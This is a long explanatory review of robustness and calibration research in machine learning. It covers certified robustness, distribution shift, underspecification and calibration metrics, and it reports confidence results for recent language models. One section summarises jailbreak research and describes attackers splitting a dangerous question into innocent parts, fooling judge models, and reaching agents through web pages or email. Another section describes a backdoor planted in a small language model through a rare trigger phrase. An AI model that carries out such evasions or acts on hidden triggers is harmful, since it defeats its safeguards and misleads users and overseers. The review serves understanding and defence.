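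Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer on 49 per cent of ImageNet test images against perturbations of size up to 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent by using an image generator to remove most of the noise before classification. Later attacks can't undo this progress, but mistakes in software can. Talluri cites a test in which He and colleagues found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

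Even if the certificate covered the woman's scan, it would guarantee only that her label is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that labeled everybody healthy would have an unlimited certified radius for every patient. Researchers can report how often certified answers are correct because they know the correct labels for their test images. The doctor is using the classifier because she doesn't know the correct label for the scan.

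### Why a classifier cannot be robust everywhere

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that a classifier cannot earn the same certificate on every realistic input unless it gives them all the same label. He assumes that the realistic inputs form a connected space, so any realistic image could be changed gradually into any other without passing through an unrealistic one. For a fixed radius ε, he calls a behaviour robust if, whenever the model shows it on one input, it also shows it on every input closer than ε to that one. Under these conditions, the model shows any robust behaviour on either all realistic inputs or none.

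To prove this, suppose the hospital's classifier labels one scan "diseased" and another "healthy". Because the space is connected, a chain of realistic scans leads from the first to the other, with each scan closer than ε to the next. If the "diseased" label is robust, the classifier must also give it to the second scan in the chain, then the third, and so on to the end. But the classifier labelled the last scan "healthy", so the "diseased" label cannot be robust.

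Any classifier that uses both labels on a connected space must therefore have some inputs near its boundary that cannot be certified. This is consistent with a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent, at which a model fails on more than a quarter of images. The theorem depends on the space being connected. If the images of each class formed separate groups at least ε apart, a classifier could be perfectly robust. Some tasks may have classes separated like this, but it seems unlikely for a disease that develops gradually. A patient whose disease is just beginning probably belongs near the boundary, and the missing certificate is then useful information for her doctor.

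Hornischer also proves a more general result that does not depend on measuring distances. It uses four principles:

- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a model sometimes fails to show a trustworthy behaviour, there is some input on which it robustly fails to show it.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that nobody can trick the model into it with a small change.

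The premises each sound reasonable, but together they imply that trustworthy behaviour has no decision boundary. The argument adapts the logician Frederic Fitch's proof that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

One way to avoid the theorem is to let the radius depend on the input, so that each image needs only some radius of its own, which may be tiny for images near the boundary. Hornischer thinks this is too weak. A typical neural network is a continuous function, so if it labels an image "stop sign" whenever its score is above 0.9, every image it labels that way is surrounded by a small ball of images with the same label. The network would count as robust however badly its developers had trained it. Setting a minimum radius would rule this out, but the original theorem would then apply again.

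Hornischer is more hopeful about a probabilistic version, which requires only that most similar inputs get the same answer, with nearer inputs counting for more. A classifier can then have a boundary without failing the definition everywhere. He leaves some difficulties unresolved, including the lottery paradox. Each ticket in a large lottery will very probably lose, so a rule that accepts whatever is probable enough would accept that each ticket will lose, even though one must win.

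Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea by measuring, for each image, the probability that a random change within the ball leaves the answer correct. Across 229 models, adversarial training usually raised this probability more than methods designed to raise it, although those methods kept more accuracy on unaltered images. Anyone using this probability has to decide how the random changes are distributed, which for a hospital means describing the scanners and patients it will have next year.

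### When the data change without an attacker

A new scanner or a different group of patients can change the inputs by far more than any certificate allows, even though nobody chose the change to do harm. The most direct way to study such shifts is to test existing models on newly collected data. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original procedure for gathering and labelling images as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the original test set.

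Models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. This counts against the worry that researchers had overfitted to the old test set, since the newest models should then have lost the most accuracy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later showed that noise in the selection of the new images had made them harder than intended, so even a careful attempt by experts to reproduce the dataset had accidentally produced a distribution shift. Correcting for this noise left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

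*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications. One contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Models trained to detect tumours in images from three of the hospitals were about 93 per cent accurate on new images from the same three, but only about 70 per cent accurate on images from a hospital not included in training. Methods designed for distribution shift mostly failed to close such gaps.

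In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, carried over to natural shifts little or not at all. The main thing that did improve robustness to natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases.

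That exception soon became much more important. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet. Without training on ImageNet's examples, CLIP scored 76.2 per cent on the standard ImageNet test, matching an older ImageNet classifier. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60.2 per cent and the older model scored 25.2.

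When the researchers then adapted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy there rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the possible causes of CLIP's robustness and concluded that the variety of the training images explained most of it and the captions very little.

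These results show that what counts as a "shift" depends on the training data. The internet has many sketches, so a sketch may be unlike the images an ImageNet model was trained on but similar to some that CLIP was trained on. Broad training data help users by covering more cases, but success on those cases does not show that the model will cope with ones its data lack. Such cases are common in medicine, since the internet has few scans from new machines. A shift can also worsen a model's calibration, so a doctor may not be able to tell from its stated confidence that accuracy has fallen.

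### Models that pass the same test and then differ

On the tissue images in WILDS, training runs that differed only in their random starting point did almost equally well at the familiar hospitals but differed by several points at the new one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the cause underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere.

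They illustrate it with an epidemic. In the simplest model, each infected person infects others at a rate β and recovers at a rate γ, and early on the number of cases grows at the rate β − γ. Early case counts determine only that difference. If it is 0.1 per day, β might be 0.2 and γ 0.1, in which case about 80 per cent of the population eventually catches the disease. But β might also be 0.6 and γ 0.5, and then only about 31 per cent do. Both pairs of rates fit the early data equally well, and more data from the same weeks would not distinguish them.

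D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in large models for medical images, language and health records. In one experiment, they trained several models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, changing only the random starting point. The models were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test, but their accuracy varied much more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. They recommend adding stress tests, which check how a model behaves under conditions that matter for its use, but these tests cover only the conditions someone thought to include.

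Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, present what they call a separation theorem. It covers measures that depend only on the inputs, right answers and model outputs in the test data, such as accuracy, calibration and the coverage of conformal prediction. The theorem states that two models can agree on every such measure but differ in deployment and in the reasons for their answers.

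The proof constructs such a pair by adding to each input a number that is always zero in the test data. One model ignores this number, and the other multiplies it by a large weight. The two models produce identical outputs on the test data, so no measure of those outputs can distinguish them. In deployment the number is sometimes one, which causes the second model to make errors. In the example that Shakhovska and colleagues ran, the first model kept an accuracy of 82 per cent, while the second model's accuracy fell to 41 per cent.

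The paper is a preprint, and its theorem rests on this constructed example. The mathematics is close to obvious, since two functions can agree on one set of inputs and differ outside it. But the example resembles a real danger. Shakhovska and colleagues also trained a small language model on data containing a rare phrase they had planted. The coverage of its predictions on clean test data stayed between 88 and 90 per cent, as it was without the planted phrase. Adding the phrase to messages in use changed the model's answer up to 99 per cent of the time.

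Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that a certifier must look inside the model, at its weights or at how its output responds to each input. This is a stronger claim than their theorem supports, because the theorem covers only testers who are limited to the original test data. A tester who set the extra number to one would find the fault from the outputs alone. Looking inside is also not enough by itself. An inspector who finds a large weight on some input still needs to know whether it belongs there, and in the paper that knowledge comes from comparison with a trusted reference. The better-supported conclusion is that agreement on a test set, however large, does not show what a model will do on a kind of input that the test set lacks.

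### Why language models made the problem harder

Researchers agreed on what counted as an attack on an image classifier. In *Position*, a paper for the ICML conference, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that there is no longer such agreement in research on attacks against language models. They think the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the problem of attacks on image classifiers, which the field had not solved either. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which develops language models, and two at ETH Zurich.

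Much of the new work concerns jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards so that it produces harmful text. Unlike a wrong label, harmful text has no formal definition. Jailbreaks also have no natural size limit. It made sense to allow only small changes to images, because a classifier that answers "dog" after an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog has not been fooled. But a model should refuse to help build a bomb however the request is worded, so researchers have to consider every possible text. Some also let the attacker retrain the model.

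A certificate requires a precise goal and a limit on the attacker. Without these, developers train models against known attacks or add filters, and Rando and colleagues see no way to calculate how much security this provides. The worst case is also harder to find, because text consists of separate words and an algorithm cannot change it gradually in the direction that raises the loss. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found better attacks than automated methods did, though their evidence for this is from 2024.

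Measurement has also become less reliable. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, and an attacker may be able to fool them. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being secure. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so researchers also have to measure how helpful a defended model remains. Companies change their models without announcing it, which makes experiments hard to repeat. These problems are worse for agents, which an attacker can reach through any web page or email they read.

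One objection that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field has finally taken on the real security problem, and that progress is slow only because this problem was always hard. They accept that demonstrating a real weakness is useful even if nobody can define the harm exactly. But they want researchers to state in each paper whether they aim to expose such a weakness or to advance scientific understanding, and for the latter they recommend small, well-defined problems such as robustness within a ball around an image. This is a reasonable division, although the ICLR organisers' complaint about convenient problems would apply to it too.

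Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier must label cats, but not dogs, as "cat", whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a dangerous question into several innocent ones, so it is unclear which outputs the model should avoid.

Some developers would settle for making failures rare by putting several layers of protection around the model. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but warn that complicated and secret defences are hard for outsiders to test.

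Rando and colleagues think newer models may be harder than older ones to break with typical attacks, but they see hardly any improvement against the best attacks. Fewer successes by ordinary attackers is a gain for a developer with millions of users, but it is much less reassuring where one success could do great harm. The lack of a dependable worst-case test matters most in those cases.

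## What do calibration and uncertainty estimates measure, and how good are they?

Since developers cannot rule out every mistake, people who rely on a model need to know how likely an output is to be wrong. Classifiers usually attach a confidence to each answer, and language models will state one on request. Developers can check these numbers by comparing them with how often the answers are right. Image classifiers' confidence mostly matches their accuracy on familiar data, at least after a simple correction. It is less dependable when the data change, and results for language models range from good to very poor.

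### The definition

Suppose a question has two possible outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease. Let Y be 1 if she has it and 0 if she doesn't, and let f(X) be the probability that the model gives. The model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it uses,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

A model's scores are calibrated if, among all patients with a score of p, a fraction p have the disease. The statistician Philip Dawid published a well-known formulation of this forecasters' standard in 1982.

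Machine-learning researchers often use a weaker version of calibration. A classifier with a thousand classes gives a thousand probabilities for every image, and no test set is large enough to check every combination of them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) considers only the model's top answer, and requires that answers with confidence p be right a fraction p of the time.

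There are dozens of other versions of calibration, and Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) abandoned an attempt to list them all in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*. They identify two main reasons for wanting calibration: forecasts should come true, and people who act on forecasts should be able to estimate their losses. Their example is a Wisconsin system that predicts each pupil's chance of graduating on time and sorts pupils into high, medium and low risk. The predicted probabilities do not match the graduation rates, but pupils in the high-risk group do graduate less often than the others. A school can therefore use the groups to decide whom to help first, but it would get the wrong number if it used the probabilities to estimate how many pupils will drop out.

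### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap is 0.1 in one bin and zero in the other, so

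ECE = ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 70 of the predictions at 0.6 had been right instead of 60, the ECE would be 0.1. But putting all 200 predictions in one bin would make the average confidence and the accuracy both 0.75, giving an ECE of 0.

A low calibration error does not make a model accurate or useful. The score that Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts helps to explain why. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which here is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong:

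Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster can expect the best score only by stating the true probabilities. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the standard way to split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is how far the frequencies in the separate bins lie from the overall frequency, c. Uncertainty is c(1 − c), which depends on the outcomes and not on the confidence scores. In the example, 140 of the 200 predictions are right, so c is 0.7, and

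- reliability = ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0² = 0.005
- resolution = ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.01
- uncertainty = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

The Brier score is therefore 0.005 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.205.

Suppose another model gives the same 200 answers, but always with a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, but it has zero resolution because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. A third model, adapted from an example by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, gives 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. It separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but its probabilities are far from the observed frequencies of 1 and 0.

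The table compares the three, with discrimination given as AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Confidence (accuracy is 70 per cent throughout) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half the answers, 0.6 for the rest | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
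| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 for right answers, 0.4 for wrong ones | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 |

If 30 per cent of the patients at the invented hospital have the disease, a classifier that gives every patient a score of 30 per cent is calibrated, but it does not help the doctor decide whom to treat. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. If testing shows that the third model's answers are always right when it gives a score of 0.6, we can replace 0.6 with 1. We can't repair the model that always gives 0.7 this way, because its scores contain no information about which answers are wrong.

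### Correcting a model's confidence

Guo and colleagues found that neural networks from 2017 were more accurate than those from a decade earlier but much more overconfident. They suggest that the overconfidence develops late in training, when a network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly but can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, the error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the predicted probabilities got worse.

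Their remedy, temperature scaling, changes a single number. A classifier first computes a score z_k for each class k, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T is normally 1. To recalibrate the model, developers choose the value of T that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in a held-out set of examples. A higher temperature lowers the confidence. With two classes, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers a confidence of 0.9 (odds of nine to one) to 0.75 (odds of three to one).

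Temperature scaling reduced one network's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent, and another's on ImageNet from 5.48 to 1.86 per cent. More flexible corrections often did worse. One that fitted a matrix of numbers raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.49 per cent, because it overfitted the small held-out set.

Temperature scaling never changes the model's answer. With two classes, it also keeps patients ranked in the same order of predicted risk, so it cannot improve discrimination. The method relies on the held-out examples used to fit the temperature coming from the same distribution as future cases. If a hospital fits the temperature on last year's scans, the correction may not suit images from a new scanner.

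### Combining many models

Another approach, called a deep ensemble, is to train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. It makes use of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, because it assumes that the networks' predictions will differ where the data don't determine the answer. That assumption fails if the networks have all learned the same mistake. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training and use, although Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit from five networks.

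Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of networks tends to lower confidence, which improves calibration if the networks are overconfident but worsens it if they are underconfident. This may be one reason why the evidence on whether ensembles improve calibration is mixed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites studies in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members.

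Bayesian methods extend the average to every possible setting of the network's parameters θ, and weight each setting by its probability given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The weights depend partly on a prior, a distribution over parameters that researchers choose before seeing the data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference replaces the true distribution over parameters with a simpler one. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and averages the outputs. These methods assume that the approximation keeps the features of the true distribution that matter for prediction. Ovadia and colleagues found that variational inference performed best under shift on small images of handwritten digits, but they had to simplify it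 for a deeper network and did not report results for the full method on ImageNet.

Evidential methods train one network to output a distribution over probabilities. For two classes, this distribution behaves like a pair of counts. Counts of 9 and 1 give an average probability of 0.9, as do counts of 90 and 10, but the larger counts leave much less doubt about that figure. The method assumes that training teaches the network to give large counts only where it has plenty of evidence. According to *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), many of the training losses in use violate this assumption, because the estimated lack of knowledge does not shrink as the data grow.

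### What happens when the data change

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues compared these approaches on images distorted in 16 ways, such as by blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the median ECE on ImageNet across the distortions, and the upper quartile, which is higher than the ECE for three-quarters of them.

| Method | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.102 | 0.164 |
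| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less well calibrated as the distortions grew stronger, and good calibration on ordinary images did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. Ensembles did best here, but their ECE was middling on a dataset of online advertisements. Most methods still gave confident answers for images that belonged to none of the classes.

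In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families. The newest designs at the time, including vision transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had studied. Their calibration also worsened so slowly under shift that Minderer and colleagues thought the loss of accuracy probably mattered more in practice. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on shifted ones. Increasing one family's initial training data about 300-fold barely changed its calibration error after temperature scaling, so Minderer and colleagues suspected that the improvement came from the design of the networks rather than from more data.

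*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recent image models stay well calibrated even under severe shifts, and that some have a lower ECE on shifted data than on ordinary data. The lower ECE may be less impressive than it sounds, because one of these models, ConvNeXt, is underconfident. If an underconfident model gets more answers wrong while its confidence stays the same, its accuracy falls towards its confidence and its ECE improves.

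The improvement also does not extend to every model or shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for geospatial images, such as those from satellites. Fitting the temperature on clear images barely changed one model's ECE on cloudy images, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Temperature scaling could hardly have done better, since the clear images contained no information about how much cloud would reduce accuracy. Ensembles helped only partly.

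### Can anyone separate chance from ignorance?

A predicted probability of 50 per cent can reflect chance in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty) or gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic uncertainty). Measures such as ECE don't distinguish between the two, but a hospital deciding whether to collect more training data would want to.

An ensemble offers one way to separate them. Suppose all ten networks give one patient a probability of 0.5, while for another patient five networks give 0.99 and five give 0.01. The average is 0.5 for both. Researchers measure the uncertainty of a prediction by its entropy H, which for two outcomes runs from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at 50 per cent, and calculate

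epistemic part = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

This difference is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the patient the networks agree about, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. It is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits for the patient they disagree about, so almost all the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

These estimates may not measure what their names suggest. If networks with the same design and training data share a mistake, the epistemic part is small even though none of them has learned to predict the case correctly. The aleatoric part depends on what information the model has about the patient. Her scan, blood results and age may leave it uncertain whether she is ill, but the slower test would settle it. A test set cannot directly check the epistemic part, because its labels record who was ill, not how much the model had learned about such patients.

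Manchingal and colleagues blame the use of a single probability distribution. In their example, the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a complete pack of cards is 1/52. If the pack might contain duplicates or jokers, a Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the possible packs, and may end up with a similar number despite knowing much less. They propose that models output second-order measures of uncertainty instead. One kind, a credal set, contains many probability distributions, so a model could give a range such as 0.2 to 0.8 when it has little information. Another, a random set, can assign probability to "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two animals.

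In a comparison on CIFAR-10 by advocates of second-order models, these models detected images from other datasets better than Bayesian methods and ensembles did, and they combined high accuracy with low calibration error. But even if a model can distinguish photographs of house numbers from photographs of animals, the width of its intervals may not match its epistemic uncertainty.

The card example also has a Bayesian answer. Someone who is unsure about the pack will revise the estimate after a few surprising draws, while someone who is sure of it will not. The distribution over possible packs records this difference, which is lost only when a program averages the distribution into one number. Manchingal and colleagues partly accept this. They grant that priors over priors can represent epistemic uncertainty, and object mainly to the computation they require. Their own approach loses the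 same information when it has to give a single probability, because it takes the centre of the credal set and ignores its width. Much of the dispute is therefore about what a model should report and how much computation is practical.

Researchers can check a probability more directly if they know the correct value. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) wrote 365 questions that contain enough information to calculate the exact probability of a statement. He put them to Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, and scored each answer as 1 minus its error. The average score was 0.918 when he asked for the probability of the statement directly, but 0.764 when he asked the model to choose between "true" and "false". Porcedda attributes the difference to a hidden third answer, "I don't know", but the evidence for this explanation is weak because he fitted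 its curve to the same questions. The test does show that a model's probability can change with the form of a question even when the evidence stays the same.

### Confidence in language models

A language model can provide several kinds of confidence. It writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt x and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these:

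p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability a language model gives an answer is the probability of one particular wording. A model that is certain about the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so that each gets a low probability. To avoid this, Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023. A tester asks the same question several times, groups the replies by meaning, and calculates the entropy over the groups. If ten replies all have different wordings, but eight mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the entropy is 0.72 bits, compared with 3.32 bits if each wording counted as a separate answer. However, semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently, because ten replies with the same false answer have an entropy of zero.

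The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which works even if the developer keeps the token probabilities secret. Users also draw conclusions from the way a model hedges or refuses to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa.

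Post-training affects both token probabilities and stated confidence. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, is fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Training it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly tends to make its token probabilities overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that, after this training, stated confidence can be better calibrated than the token probabilities. Common tests may add to the overconfidence, because most give no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

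The damage does not seem inevitable. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model according to its token-level confidence. The method improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard questions, asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. All the models it tested early that year were poorly calibrated, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports calibration errors above 70 per cent for most models. Such results were likely because the exam's makers had kept questions that leading models got wrong, and even a calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it had got them wrong.

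Newer models have done much better on some tests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the lowest expected calibration error, at 0.12, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.13. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008, while Gemini's was still 0.12.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests stated confidence by putting 200 private four-option questions to 15 models three times. The questions cover physical scenarios, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close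 to the 0.105 of the one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score was the same as Claude's to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards discrimination as well as calibration, so it cannot by itself show which model's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. The results do show that models from the same company and generation can differ enormously.

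Calibration can be much worse when a model predicts its own success at hard research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematics problems, all in geometric analysis, that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. They removed 13 problems, mostly because these were already solved or badly stated. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7 per cent on the other 87 but solved nine, or 10.3 per cent. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score 0.351. Giving every problem a 10 per cent chance would have produced a Brier score of about 0.093, though nobody knew the success rate in advance.

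The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a confidence of at least 75 per cent, and five of the other 70. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider discrimination less useful than calibration once a model is in use, but a mathematician choosing which problems to try first needs this ranking. The AUROC is a rough estimate because the model solved only nine problems, some of them closely linked. The experiment also cannot show how the model's confidence behaves below 50 per cent.

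*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that search for evidence before answering. In its highest confidence band, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 per cent and was right about 82 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. Across models from six companies, 72 per cent of wrong answers came with a confidence above 80 per cent. That last figure does not by itself prove miscalibration, because a model that gives every answer a confidence of 95 per cent and is right 95 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though all its wrong answers have a confidence above 80 per cent.

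Developers could publish calibration results themselves, since most benchmarks already record whether each answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey. Where developers don't publish these results, users have to rely on small outside studies.

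Even a well-calibrated model can leave its readers overconfident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who had read those answers and the models' explanations. For one model, the ECE was 0.104 for the model's confidence and 0.264 for the readers'. The readers were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.589 against the model's 0.751. Changing the explanations to reflect the model's confidence lowered the readers' ECE to 0.150.

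## What does a calibrated 90 per cent say about one case?

A calibrated score of 90 per cent means that about 90 per cent of the patients who get that score have the disease. It is also a sensible probability for any one of them if the doctor knows nothing else about the patient that is relevant to the disease, but doctors usually know much more. Researchers have therefore developed methods whose guarantees hold for smaller groups of patients. They have also proved that no useful method can extend such guarantees to every individual without further assumptions.

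### One score, two groups

Suppose the classifier gives 1,000 patients at the invented hospital a score of 90 per cent, and 900 of them have the disease. The score is calibrated, but 200 of these patients take a drug that can make a healthy person's blood results look abnormal, and the classifier has no record of who takes it.

| Patients with a score of 90 per cent | Number | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
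| Not taking the drug | 800 | 784 | 98 per cent |
| Taking the drug | 200 | 116 | 58 per cent |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90 per cent |

The woman who came in this morning has the same score. Among patients like her, the frequency is 58 per cent for those who take the drug and 98 per cent for those who don't. A tester who only compares scores with outcomes would not notice the difference, because the errors in the two groups cancel out.

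This does not make 90 per cent wrong. It is the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of the groups:

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.9

For someone who knows only the score, 90 per cent is the right figure. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) makes this point more generally. If two forecasters each make full use of their information and one has more, the better-informed forecasts vary among cases that the other forecaster gives the same probability, but they average out to that probability. Dawid adds that anyone who has the extra information should use it, so the doctor should ask the woman about her medicines.

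### The reference class problem

The drug is unlikely to be the only relevant fact. Suppose the woman takes it and has a sister with the disease, and that 97 per cent of high-scoring patients with an affected sister are ill. She then belongs to one group in which 58 per cent are ill and another in which 97 per cent are. The hospital could count the patients who belong to both groups, but it may have seen only two, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

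The reference class of a single case is the group whose frequency gives the case its probability, and the difficulty of choosing one is the reference class problem. The logician John Venn discussed it in 1866. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but this rule does not help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other.

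Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, quote a puzzle of this kind from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attended a rodeo, and only ten paid. Ten of the spectators were boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99 per cent if we treat him as a spectator, 10 per cent if we treat him as a scout and 33 per cent if we treat him as a Canadian.

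If those figures are exact counts, Alfred must have paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. The question stays open if the figures are estimates from earlier rodeos, as a hospital's figures are estimates from earlier patients.

Narrower classes also give less precise estimates. Dawid describes a choice between forecasts that use detailed information about a person and forecasts that use only a few characteristics but are easier to validate. He thinks courts and others may reasonably prefer the simpler kind, and that a statute could list the characteristics to consider.

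A reference class can also be a set of one person's results. In another of Dawid's examples, Karl, a student, is about to sit a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his results in other subjects, or from other students' results in statistics. Even Karl's own failure rate over endless attempts at the same exam might not be his risk of failing the first. If every failure makes him less confident, his long-run rate depends partly on how the first attempt goes.

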